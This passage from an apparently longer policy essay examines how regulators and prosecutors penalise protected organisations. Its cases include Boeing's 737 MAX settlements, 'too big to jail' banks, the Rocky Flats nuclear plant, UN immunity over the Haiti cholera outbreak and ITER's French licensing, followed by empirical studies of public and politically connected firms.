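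In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and settled the case the same day. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) set the total at 2.51 billion dollars, but less than a tenth of that, 243.6 million, was a fine. Another 500 million went to the victims' families and 1.77 billion to airlines that had been unable to fly the aircraft. Boeing could subtract what it had already paid the airlines. A year earlier it had estimated that compensating them would cost 8.3 billion, so this part of the settlement may have cost it nothing extra.

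The fine was at the bottom of the range in the sentencing guidelines, although Boeing had obstructed the first six months of the investigation and had a criminal conviction from 1989 and a non-prosecution agreement from 2006. It equalled the amount Boeing had saved on training. A fine of that size only cancels the gain, so a company that thinks it has an even chance of being caught can still expect to profit. But Boeing's owners had to bear the fine, because the company agreed not to claim a tax deduction for it or recover it from anyone else.

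Prosecutors decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, an outsider who checks whether a company is keeping its promises. They reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not helped with it. Boeing reported on its own progress instead.

### Breach and second settlement

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department (2024) told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The breach did not concern the panel, but prosecutors later criticised Boeing for not integrating the programme with its safety and quality work.

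Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected to a provision on diversity in the choice of a monitor, and to the court's limited role in the monitor's appointment and work. After the change of administration in January 2025, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and negotiated a non-prosecution agreement. The three deals compare as follows.

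| | Deferred prosecution, 2021 | Plea deal, 2024 (rejected) | Non-prosecution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million, or $487.2 million if the judge gave no credit for 2021 | $243.6 million |
| Money for families | $500 million | Set by the court | $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance, safety and quality | No fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |
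| Supervision | Boeing reports to prosecutors | Independent monitor and three years of probation | Consultant chosen by Boeing, for two years |

The second settlement brought Boeing's total fine to twice its gain, which the Justice Department considered the legal maximum. But it dropped the conviction, the probation and the independent monitor. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) also counts spending on safety and compliance from July 2024, so ten months of spending already counted towards the required $455 million when Boeing signed.

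Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe, but that he could not refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

Some of the families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. The judges held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was no longer anything to challenge, and that the law on victims' rights did not let them review whether the dismissal was a good decision. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, and its ruling took effect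 in June, according to the Justice Department's online case record, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

These rulings leave prosecutors largely free to decide what happens when a company breaks such an agreement. As with the bank that promises never to make a second loan, the two parties can agree to abandon the threat, and nobody else can enforce it. The government can bring the charge again if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement, but it had the same power in 2024.

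### Did Boeing's importance protect it?

In the Justice Department's *Government's Consolidated Response in Support of the Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), prosecutors gave a different explanation for the limited penalties. They argued that they could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the fraud had caused the crashes, although Judge O'Connor had found that it did under a lower standard of proof. They also said they could not prove that Boeing had gained more than the $243.6 million it saved on training. The maximum fine was therefore twice that amount, $487.2 million, and it could have fallen to $500,000 if a jury had not accepted the figure for the gain. A jury had already acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot in 2022.

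A small manufacturer would have had the same advantages, so the size of the fines is poor evidence of special treatment. However, prosecutors defended a plea deal with a fixed sentence partly on grounds that applied mainly to large companies. They argued that uncertainty could make it harder for Boeing to manage its creditors and the risk of losing government contracts, which could harm its employees, pensioners and customers. They acknowledged that a federal judge in Massachusetts had found this reasoning unconvincing. PBS reported that a Boeing lawyer called the company "a pillar of the national economy" at the October 2024 hearing.

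The clearest sign of leniency is that Boeing escaped conviction in 2025 after agreeing to plead guilty a year earlier. Boeing's importance may have contributed, but the company was just as important in 2024, when prosecutors insisted on a conviction. The change of administration is a more obvious explanation. Prosecutors themselves cited the FAA's closer supervision of Boeing and the risk of losing at trial. They also reported, in the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025), that the families of more than 110 victims supported a settlement or did not oppose this one.

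### Why a contract ban was unlikely

A conviction would not have automatically excluded Boeing from federal contracts. Officials in each agency can suspend a contractor while a case is pending or debar it from new contracts, usually for up to three years. Procurement rules allow them to do this to protect the government but not to punish the company. They can also make exceptions if they have a compelling reason to keep buying from the company.

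Defence brought in about a third of Boeing's revenue in 2023, according to Fortune's *Boeing's guilty plea to criminal charge means it now needs a Pentagon* (2024), so a contract ban would have hurt the company far more than the fine. But the armed forces could not have replaced Boeing's tankers and helicopters quickly. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, called a ban "a hopeless dead end" in The Seattle Times' *Why US government may still do business with Boeing* (2024).

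Boeing did lose contracts once, when the government had another supplier. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space units because employees had obtained confidential documents from Lockheed Martin, its rival in rocket launches. The suspension lasted 20 months, and the Air Force also moved launches worth about $1 billion to Lockheed. In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses, so the Air Force could no longer punish one by turning to the other. That year Boeing paid $615 million to settle the matter and a separate hiring scandal. The Air Force let it keep competing for contracts, citing a "compelling national interest", according to Fortune (2024).

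The charge over the 737 MAX did not stop the government from buying from Boeing either. On 21 March 2025, while the case was pending, the Air Force chose Boeing over Lockheed to build its next fighter, the F-47. Four days later Judge O'Connor set a date for Boeing's trial, which never took place.

### Banks that were "too big to jail"

Prosecutors have been similarly reluctant to seek convictions of large banks. If a bank is convicted of money laundering in the United States, its regulator must consider withdrawing its licence. In December 2012 HSBC, a British bank, admitted that poor controls had let drug traffickers launder at least 881 million dollars through its American business. It had also processed payments that broke American sanctions. HSBC paid 1.92 billion dollars, about a month's profit, under a deferred prosecution agreement.

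In March 2013 the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them when a charge might damage the national or even the world economy. Critics said these banks were "too big to jail". Holder later said that people had misunderstood him and that no bank was immune.

Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee investigated the HSBC decision and published *Too Big to Jail* in July 2016. They found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled the department's own money-laundering specialists, who had recommended prosecuting HSBC. In September 2012 the British finance minister, George Osborne, had also written to the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve to warn that a prosecution could cause financial instability. The investigators belonged to the party opposing the administration and published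 in an election year. The recommendation and the letter are documented, but the report's claim that British pressure influenced the outcome is an inference.

Two large banks did plead guilty in 2014. BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly 9 billion dollars for breaking sanctions, and Credit Suisse paid 2.6 billion for helping Americans evade tax. Neither failed as a result, although Credit Suisse collapsed for other reasons in 2023. But regulators had let both keep their American licences, and without that assurance prosecutors might not have insisted on guilty pleas. Agreeing beforehand not to impose the most severe consequences of a conviction makes it much less dangerous to a bank, but also a weaker punishment.

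Prosecutors dropped the 2012 charges against HSBC when its deferred prosecution agreement ended in December 2017. The next month, the bank signed another over misconduct in currency trading.

### Was Boeing rescued in 2020?

The government never gave Boeing a rescue loan during the pandemic, though people often describe the company as having been bailed out. In March 2020, with the 737 MAX grounded and air travel collapsing, Boeing asked for at least 60 billion dollars in public and private support for American aircraft manufacturers, including loan guarantees. Later that month Congress set aside 17 billion dollars for loans to companies critical to national security, and reporters and politicians generally assumed that most of it was meant for Boeing.

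One condition of the loans was that the government could take a stake in the borrower. Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said he would look at other options if the government insisted on a stake. On 30 April Boeing sold 25 billion dollars of bonds to private investors and said it did not plan to seek federal loans.

The government still helped indirectly. In late March the Federal Reserve had promised to buy corporate bonds, which calmed the market in which Boeing was about to borrow. Boeing partly credited federal programmes for the demand for its bonds. Congress also gave passenger airlines, which were Boeing's customers, 25 billion dollars for wages, and the Pentagon began paying large contractors a bigger share of their costs in advance. These measures, which covered whole industries or markets, may well have kept Boeing out of bankruptcy, but this is difficult to show.

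Boeing paid 5.15 percent on its ten-year bonds, about 4.5 percentage points more than the US government paid to borrow for the same period. Lenders would have accepted a much lower rate if they had been sure the government would repay them. They may still have thought a rescue was possible, and the rate might have been higher if they had not.

Boeing's investors also paid for its later losses. In October 2024, after another safety crisis and during a long strike, the company raised about 24 billion dollars by selling new shares, which left existing shareholders owning a smaller part of it. If Boeing had gone bankrupt, the government would almost certainly have kept its military production going. But it could have done that without protecting the shareholders, so they had reason to fear large losses.

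State support in ordinary years is better documented than a bailout. For example, in 2013 Washington State extended tax breaks for aircraft makers, mainly benefiting Boeing, that it valued at $8.7 billion through 2040. The state ended the most important tax break in 2020 after the World Trade Organization ruled against it.

### The penalties that cost Boeing most

The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing far more than any fine. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and did not clear it to fly again until 18 November 2020. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at 18.6 billion dollars, 38 times the two criminal fines combined. The estimate included compensation for airlines and the expense of building aircraft that Boeing could not deliver.

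The FAA was slow to act, however. China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the European Union and many other countries followed before the United States did. The FAA said it had been waiting for evidence linking the two crashes, which may be true. But foreign regulators had less reason to protect Boeing, and once they had closed their airspace to the aircraft, the FAA had little to gain by delaying.

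After the door panel failure, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month. Inspections and the strike kept production below that for most of 2024, so the cap probably cost Boeing most in 2025, after output had recovered. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The cap prevented Boeing from expanding production but let current production continue, so the FAA could keep it in place for 21 months without cutting off airlines or suppliers.

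The money Boeing paid over the panel failure also went mostly to its customers. Boeing gave Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation, while the FAA proposed a fine of only $3.1 million in September 2025 for the panel failure and other violations, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

Two chief executives lost their jobs. The board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, although he left with about 62 million dollars in shares and pension benefits. Calhoun announced his departure in March 2024, less than three months after the panel failure. In August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed a shareholder suit that sought to make directors and officers pay for the failures behind the accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

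Customers cancelled more than 600 orders for the 737 MAX in 2020, though many would have cut their orders that year anyway because of the pandemic. Orders recovered from 2021. Boeing's deliveries fell from 528 aircraft in 2023 to 348 in 2024 and rose to 600 in 2025. Boeing's only large competitor, Airbus, had sold most of its production for years ahead, so an airline that switched from Boeing would have had to join the back of Airbus's queue.

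## Penalties for state-run and international projects

Boeing has customers and shareholders, so somebody loses money when a regulator grounds its aircraft. Governments directly fund some projects that have neither, because they want what the projects produce, and any fine comes out of the public money that pays for the work. The American nuclear weapons plants worked this way for decades, and international organisations such as the United Nations (UN) and the fusion project ITER still do.

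### How the Energy Department policed its own contractors

The US government owns its nuclear weapons plants and hires companies and universities to run them. In 1974 Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate commercial reactors, but left the weapons plants outside its authority. The Energy Department, which took over the plants in 1977, wrote the nuclear safety rules for its contractors, inspected their work and decided how much to pay them. It also had to deliver warheads to the Pentagon on time.

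The department reimbursed a contractor's costs and paid a fee on top. Part of the fee depended on how the department rated the contractor's performance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the department also promised to pay the damages contractors would owe after a nuclear accident, even if they had been grossly negligent. Berkeley Lab, one of the department's laboratories, describes this indemnity as a form of self-insurance.

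Since the government paid for both precautions and accidents, a contractor saved little by skimping on safety equipment and lost little if the equipment failed, though it could still lose its fee or the contract. How careful it was therefore depended largely on what the department rewarded, and when the department was short of warhead parts, it had reason to reward output.

The U.S. Congress' *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988* (August 1988) renewed the indemnity and made it mandatory for every contractor doing nuclear work for the Department of Energy. In return, the act required the department to take enforcement action against indemnified contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules, and added civil penalties of up to $100,000 a day for each violation.

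But the act exempted seven institutions by name, according to the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities*. Most were universities or other non-profit bodies. The exemption covered the University of California for Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that designed the nuclear parts of American warheads, and the telephone company AT&T, which ran the Sandia laboratories without a fee. Defenders of the exemption usually argued that a university earning little or nothing from a laboratory would have to pay fines out of money meant for teaching, which resembles the judgment-proof problem.

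In 2005 Congress ended the exemption, but only for contracts signed on or after 8 August that year, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Congress also capped a non-profit contractor's penalties at the fees it earned under the contract in a year. If a university earns 5 million dollars a year for running a laboratory, its penalties cannot exceed 5 million dollars, however serious the violations.

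The department that imposes these penalties still wants the contractor's output. It didn't issue its rules of procedure until 1993. Under a 2019 amendment, it penalises contractors of the National Nuclear Security Administration, its own weapons agency, through that agency. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended that outside bodies regulate nearly all safety at the department's sites, but Congress never made the change. An independent board that Congress created in 1988 can investigate the weapons sites and make public recommendations but can't impose fines.

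### The raid on Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for nuclear warheads. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, and Rockwell International then ran it until the end of 1989. On 6 June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which belonged to another part of the government.

Environmental law gave them the authority to do this. The Energy Department had long claimed that its nuclear work was exempt from hazardous-waste law, but a federal court in Tennessee rejected that claim in 1984. Rockwell later pleaded guilty only to violations of waste and water law. Prosecutors brought no charges over nuclear safety, which the department itself regulated.

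Special Grand Jury 89-2 spent more than two years on the case. Its *Colorado Federal District Court Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury* (January 1992) accused the department of failing to stress to Rockwell that the plant had to obey environmental law. It also found that Rockwell "controlled DOE through the flow of information" about conditions at the plant. The jurors wanted to indict three department officials, five Rockwell employees and EG&G, the company that replaced Rockwell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury's Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*. The US attorney in Colorado, Mike Norton, refused because he thought the evidence was too weak.

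Rockwell pleaded guilty in March 1992 to five felonies and five misdemeanours, including storing radioactive and toxic waste in leaking boxes. It agreed to pay $18.5 million, then the second-largest environmental fine in American history after Exxon's $125 million for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

Judge Sherman Finesilver accepted the plea in June. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), he noted that Rockwell might have avoided paying any fine if a court had convicted it on every charge, because indemnity clauses in its contract could have left taxpayers with the cost. If he was right, a settlement was the safer way to make the company pay anything, and the indemnity weakened the prosecutors' position before any trial.

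That does not explain why no individual faced a felony charge. A House subcommittee found that prosecutors had made this their "bottom line" in the talks, although investigators had significant evidence of crimes by Rockwell officials, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). In 1994 the Justice Department admitted that it had not handled the case perfectly but denied any improper political influence, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats A-Plant*. Charges against individuals would also have been hard to prove, because Rockwell maintained that the Energy Department had known about its practices, a defence that is easier to make when a company's customer is also its regulator.

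### What Rockwell paid and what taxpayers paid

Environmentalists denounced the plea deal, according to Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville*, and critics have long said that the fine was smaller than the bonuses the department had paid Rockwell for running the plant. The government later joined a whistle-blower's lawsuit that accused Rockwell of overbilling. In 1999 a jury found that the company had obtained some of those bonuses by making false statements about its handling of waste, and the court tripled the damages to about $4.2 million. Rockwell had tried to cancel its guilty plea when the government joined the suit, but an appeals court held it to the agreement in 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine*.

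Rockwell also lost the contract, but the department kept its system of performance awards. In the month of Rockwell's plea, GAO, the audit office of Congress, published *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992), which examined how a raised rating had earned the new contractor an award fee.

The clean-up, which ended in 2005, cost federal taxpayers about $10 billion in 2005 prices, according to GAO. Contractors earned about $630 million in fees from the work. Rockwell's fine, adjusted for inflation, was about a quarter of 1 percent of the clean-up's cost.

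In 2008 a judge ordered Dow and Rockwell to pay the plant's neighbours $925 million because contamination had lowered the value of nearby property, according to Claims Journal's *Former Rocky Flats Contractors Ordered to Pay $925 Million* (2008). An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2010, and the case was settled for $375 million in 2016. Because of the indemnity, the case cost the companies little in the end. The Energy Department reimbursed Dow's whole share, $131 million, in January 2017. Boeing had bought Rockwell's defence business in 1996. In 2014 the department agreed to pay $4.5 million towards legal fees Boeing had spent on claims over the plant, according to Nartker's *DOE Agrees to Pay Boeing $4.5 Million in Rocky Flats Legal Fees* (2014).

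The indemnity helped the neighbours because they could collect from the government instead of depending on what a contractor could afford. But they had to wait more than 25 years after the raid, and the companies that had run the plant had almost no financial stake in the outcome.

In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly waived the federal government's immunity. That October, Congress waived the immunity for hazardous-waste violations. Unlike a federal fine, a state fine at least takes money out of the federal budget.

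### Organisations that courts cannot reach

Most international organisations have legal immunity, which protects them from being sued or prosecuted in a country's courts. Governments grant it so that no single state can control an organisation through its own courts, but it also prevents people harmed by the organisation from suing it there.

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of Nepalese UN peacekeepers whose sewage had reached a river. Nearly 10,000 people died and more than 800,000 fell ill. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from every kind of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity, but it must provide a way to settle private claims. The UN's agreement with Haiti promised a standing claims commission for this purpose, as *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* explains, but no such commission ever sat.

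Lawyers brought claims to the UN for more than 5,000 cholera victims in Haiti. After 15 months the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable" because they would involve reviewing political and policy matters, according to Opinio Juris' *UN Flatly Rejects Haiti Cholera Claim* (2013). Victims then sued in New York. In August 2016 the Second Circuit appeals court dismissed the case in *Georges v. United Nations*, holding that the UN kept its immunity whether or not it had provided a way to settle claims. In 2018, in *LaVenture v. United Nations*, the same court rejected the argument that the UN had waived its immunity in reports it published in the 1990s.

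Philip Alston, a UN adviser on human rights, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". *Case of the Day* (2016), a post on the lawyer's blog Letters Blogatory, says "legally indefensible" is clearly wrong, given the court's ruling, but that the UN should still offer victims some remedy. Both points seem right. The promise to settle claims was binding, but only the UN could decide whether to honour it.

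The likely cost helps explain the refusal. The claimants had asked for at least $50,000 for each person who fell ill. Paying that to every victim would have cost $40 billion, about five times the UN's yearly peacekeeping budget. The UN has little money beyond what its members contribute, so governments that had not agreed to pay would have had to cover the cost. In December 2016 the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, apologised and proposed a plan worth about $400 million, funded by voluntary contributions. Governments gave only a small part of it.

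Immunity is weaker for organisations that do business. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), an arm of the World Bank, lent money for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Nearby farmers and fishermen sued it in the United States, saying the plant had polluted their air, land and water. An American law of 1945 gave international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which was then almost complete. Foreign governments later lost their immunity for commercial activities with a close enough connection to the United States, but the IFC argued that its own immunity had not changed. In February 2019 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by 7 votes to 1, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*.

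The villagers still lost, because the lower courts decided that their case was really about conduct in India, which kept it outside the commercial exception. The Supreme Court declined to hear it again in 2022. Its earlier ruling did not help the victims in Haiti either, because the convention, as well as the 1945 law, gives the UN immunity.

### ITER accepts French safety law

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, and it will never sell electricity. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it. These members supply most of the components themselves and share the other costs.

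ITER has immunity, but it must still obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing and the environment under the treaty its founders signed in November 2006, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Any council decision on these subjects needs the consent of Euratom, the European nuclear body that hosts the project, so the other members cannot outvote the host on safety.

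The treaty gives people harmed by ITER much weaker protection. The seven members must agree unanimously before the organisation can give up its immunity from a lawsuit, and they are not liable for its debts. If damages exceeded its budget and insurance, the members would have to vote unanimously again to raise more money. A victim might therefore face some of the same obstacles as the Haitians. France's power over ITER comes from the licence, which the organisation needs before it can build or operate anything.

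France authorised the ITER plant in 2012. In 2013 ASN, the regulator that later stopped EDF's reactors, set a "hold point": ITER could not start assembling the tokamak without ASN's approval. The tokamak is the ring-shaped machine in which magnets will confine hot gas. ITER requested approval in February 2021.

ASN refused in a letter of 25 January 2022. ASN (2022) wrote that ITER had not shown that it could limit workers' radiation exposure and had not finished designing the shielding. Heavier shielding would increase the load on the concrete slab under the machine, and the slab had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings. The first two of the nine steel sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber at the centre of the machine, also had the wrong dimensions where they were to be welded. ASN urged ITER not to do anything to them that would be hard to reverse.

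ITER's head of safety played down the letter, saying that hold points were a customary part of licensing and that this one had not affected the schedule so far (Perrier, 2022, *Tokamak assembly hold point*). In May 2022 ITER lowered the first section into the pit, which the hold point allowed as long as nobody welded it. It later had to lift the section out for repairs (World Nuclear News, *ITER component removed for repairs*). ITER had also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of its heat shields.

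The hold point therefore probably caused only a small part of ITER's delay, because the defects needed repair anyway. Its main benefit was to stop ITER from welding faulty sections together, which would have made the repairs much harder. As with EDF's cracked pipes, the regulator, ASN, depended partly on the operator's reports. ITER itself had identified the errors in the vessel and told ASN about other uncertainties in its safety case.

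The hold point was still in force in 2026. Six of the nine sections were in place by July, according to ITER (2026), but ITER may not weld them together until the regulator agrees. The regulator, called ASNR since its 2025 merger, expected a new application that year. It carried out five inspections in 2025, the minimum under ITER's original agreement with France. It found that ITER was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes.

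ASNR also relaxed a rule in April 2026, when it agreed that the vessel no longer had to meet French and European standards for pressure equipment. ITER's director-general had made this change a priority. ITER (2026) explained that magnetic forces, not the pressure of the cooling water, determine how strong the vessel must be. That is a sound technical reason, and the vessel remains under nuclear safety supervision. But the decision also helps a late project keep to its timetable, so whether it was a concession will depend on how strict the replacement standards are.

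ASN could have fined ITER instead, but the fine would have come from the seven members' contributions. The refusal hurt the project's managers more directly, because it threatened the timetable on which their governments judged them. The timetable that ITER proposed in 2024 added about 5 billion euros to the project's cost. Members cannot easily escape the cost of delay by leaving, because they would still owe their share of the construction cost.

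### CERN's shared rules

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a weaker form of outside supervision. Its site straddles the French-Swiss border, and for years the two parts followed different radiation rules even though the accelerators formed a single installation. In November 2010 CERN signed one agreement with both countries, which took effect in September 2011. It lets their authorities monitor the site while recognising CERN's status as an international organisation, according to ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010).

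ITER has to apply for a French licence like any other nuclear operator. CERN remains independent of its host states, France and Switzerland, and discusses with them how to reach a common standard of safety. Fifteen years after the three parties made this agreement, CERN's legal adviser on safety said it had kept the laboratory in line with best practice in both countries. She works for CERN, so she is not neutral, and a forum of this kind has not yet been tested, as ITER's arrangement has, by a regulator refusing permission to a large project.

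### Why an outsider could say no

ITER's immunity mattered less than the UN's because the French regulator controls ITER's licence and can act before any harm occurs, without suing anyone. The victims in Haiti could only go to court afterwards, and immunity stopped them there. France also has a stake in ITER's safety because it will be left with the plant. After the experiments end, ITER will hand the machine and a decommissioning fund to France and have no further responsibility for it, unless the two agree otherwise. If ITER cut corners on safety, France would have to deal with the consequences.

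A host country's law protects people only if the host is in a strong enough position to enforce it, and Haiti had much less power over the UN. The peacekeepers were helping to keep order in a poor country that had just suffered an earthquake, and its government could hardly threaten to send them home over a claims commission.

ITER was also easy to stop because nobody needs its output soon. Delays disappoint scientists and cost governments money, but they don't cut off anyone's electricity. ITER therefore shows that governments can put a joint project under an outside regulator, but it provides much less evidence about whether the regulator could hold up a project its members urgently needed.

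Rocky Flats is a harder test, since it was the country's only large source of plutonium cores. The Energy Department stopped plutonium work there at the end of 1989 because of safety problems and never resumed production. The government had treated the plant as indispensable for decades, but it managed without a replacement and made no new cores for its stockpile until 2007. The end of the Cold War made this possible, and the government might well have reopened the plant if the Soviet Union had survived.

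## What the data show about protected firms and safety

TEPCO, Boeing and Rocky Flats are famous cases because something went badly wrong at each. Nobody investigates protected firms for serious accidents they never had, so the famous cases cannot show whether protection makes accidents more likely. Testing that requires comparing many protected firms with similar unprotected ones. Economists and political scientists have made several such comparisons, but most studied something close to an expected rescue, such as public ownership or a limit on liability, rather than the expectation itself.

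### Public and private owners

The largest comparison of penalties comes from the United States, where governments own many power plants, hospitals and water utilities that do the same work as private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

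Public plants and hospitals were about 20 percent more likely than private ones to be "high-priority violators", facilities that fail to meet core requirements of the air law, often persistently. Only about 5 percent of plants and hospitals had this status in a given year, so the gap amounts to one extra violator a year for every hundred public facilities. The gap was 9 percent for breaches of any kind. Public water utilities committed 14 percent more health violations than private ones and 29 percent more violations of testing and reporting rules. The testing violations are probably better evidence of how well a utility is managed, because a utility can exceed a health limit if its river was already dirty, whereas taking samples depends on its staff.

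When public plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules, regulators were about 20 percent less likely to fine them than private ones. But regulators were only about 1 percent less likely to impose any sanction, such as a warning or an order, and 3 percent less likely to take formal action against a public water utility. Neither of these last two gaps was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still count the water result as evidence of leniency, partly because their data cover almost every facility in the country. Even with complete data, though, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 percent of the time. Regulators therefore seem to have responded to public violators about as often as to private ones, but fined them less often. A regulator might well do this if it thought that fining a public hospital would only punish taxpayers.

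Konisky and Teodoro controlled for each facility's size and past record, its state, and the income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up of its county, but they could not control for every difference. For example, governments often run services that private owners do not want, and those may be harder to run well. When they extended the comparison to every large source of air pollution, the gap in compliance between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the greater variety of facilities, which is plausible, but the finding for plants and hospitals may therefore not apply to industry in general.

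Public ownership of a water utility is very different from an expected rescue. A private water company is as much a monopoly as a city water department, and its customers need it just as much, so regulators' leniency toward indispensable firms would benefit both and can't explain the gap in compliance between them. Konisky and Teodoro argue that part of the reason is that a private utility can ask a price regulator to let it recover the cost of compliance, while a public manager has to persuade elected officials to raise the money. If that is right, some public utilities break the rules because they are short of cash, which is nearly the opposite of a soft budget constraint.

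The rest of their explanation has more to do with protection. A regulator cannot realistically close a public agency, may sympathise with its managers, and must expect them to have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, for example, lost a series of court cases over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

### Chinese companies with friends in government

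Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, counted workplace deaths in listed Chinese companies in mining, oil, chemicals, metals and construction between 2008 and 2013. Their sample contained 1,475 company-years (one company observed for one year) and 1,332 deaths. They called a company politically connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or deputy mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least that rank.

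Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at unconnected ones. After Fisman and Wang allowed for size, industry, province, profits and state ownership, the rate at connected companies was still about three times as high. They then looked only at companies that gained or lost a connected executive during those years. These companies were more alike in size and investment, and their death rate was still more than twice as high with a connection as without one.

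Connections seem to have kept inspectors away. In this narrower group, newspapers reported no major safety violations at connected companies in years without deaths, while the rate at unconnected companies was 4.6 percent. Reports were so few that this difference could be due to chance, but connected companies also received pollution fines in 7 percent of company-years, compared with 17 percent for the others. In years with a fatal accident, the rate of reported safety violations was 16 percent for both groups.

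The protection therefore ended once somebody had died. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, the shares of connected companies fell about 8 percent more than those of unconnected ones. Connected companies had been more profitable than others, but they lost that advantage in the year after an accident. After a year with a death, 45 percent of connected companies were still connected, compared with 64 percent after a year without one.

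The government protected TEPCO's lenders after the accident. Shareholders in the Chinese companies, by contrast, could expect to lose money if workers died, yet more workers died anyway. One reason may be that the executives lost less than the shareholders. In 19 of the 26 cases in which a company lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, the departing executives took senior jobs at other companies. Managers who expect another senior job have less to fear from an accident than their shareholders do, and without inspections nobody makes them fix hazards beforehand.

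The main weakness of this evidence is that companies choose their executives. A company about to open a dangerous mine might hire a former mayor to obtain the permits, and deaths would then rise because of the mine. Fisman and Wang checked several explanations of this kind, including differences in how honestly companies reported deaths, and found little support for them, but they still describe their results as suggestive.

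A change in the rules for promoting officials gives some further support. Between 2005 and the middle of 2014, 20 of China's 31 provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" policies, which barred local officials from promotion if deaths in their area exceeded a limit. Death rates fell afterwards, mostly at connected companies. Fisman and Wang also found that connected companies received fewer pollution fines after the change, and they suspect that these companies began to use their influence to pollute instead. The timing of adoption was not random, since provinces with more coal mining were more likely to adopt the policy.

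### Cities where state firms dominate

In 2006 China's central government also began to judge local officials by whether they met pollution targets. Maurel and Pernet (2020), in *New evidence on the soft budget constraint*, found that cities with polluting industries then cut their sulphur dioxide emissions substantially, but that cities where state-owned firms had a strong presence did not. At the average target, cities where state firms did not dominate cut emissions by 4.9 percent. Average income per person was almost the same in both groups, so income does not explain the difference. Maurel and Pernet conclude that state firms still had soft budget constraints.

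Maurel and Pernet-Coudrier (2020), in a working paper also called *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint*, compared industries instead of cities. They used emissions from 296 industries in 228 cities between 2002 and 2007. The government had targeted 140 of those cities for pollution control by placing them in special zones. In those zones, the policy cut emissions from heavily polluting industries, but by less where state firms produced more of the industry's output. They estimated a 42 percent difference in the reduction between industries where state firms produced 33 percent of output and those where they produced 1.3 percent.

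Their coefficients imply that the cut shrinks to nothing once state firms produce about 23 percent of an industry's output. When they split the industries into two groups, they found a significant cut where private firms dominated but not where state firms did.

But it is less clear that the 2006 policy caused the cuts. If it did, emissions from polluting industries in the target cities should not have been falling relative to the comparison group before 2006. Yet relative to 2002 and to the other cities and industries, their emissions were already 22 to 34 percent lower in 2003–2005, compared with 37 to 40 percent lower in 2006 and 2007. The paper dismisses the earlier differences because they were not statistically significant, but estimates that large look more like an existing trend than evidence that there was none. The data also end in 2007, less than halfway through the five-year plan.

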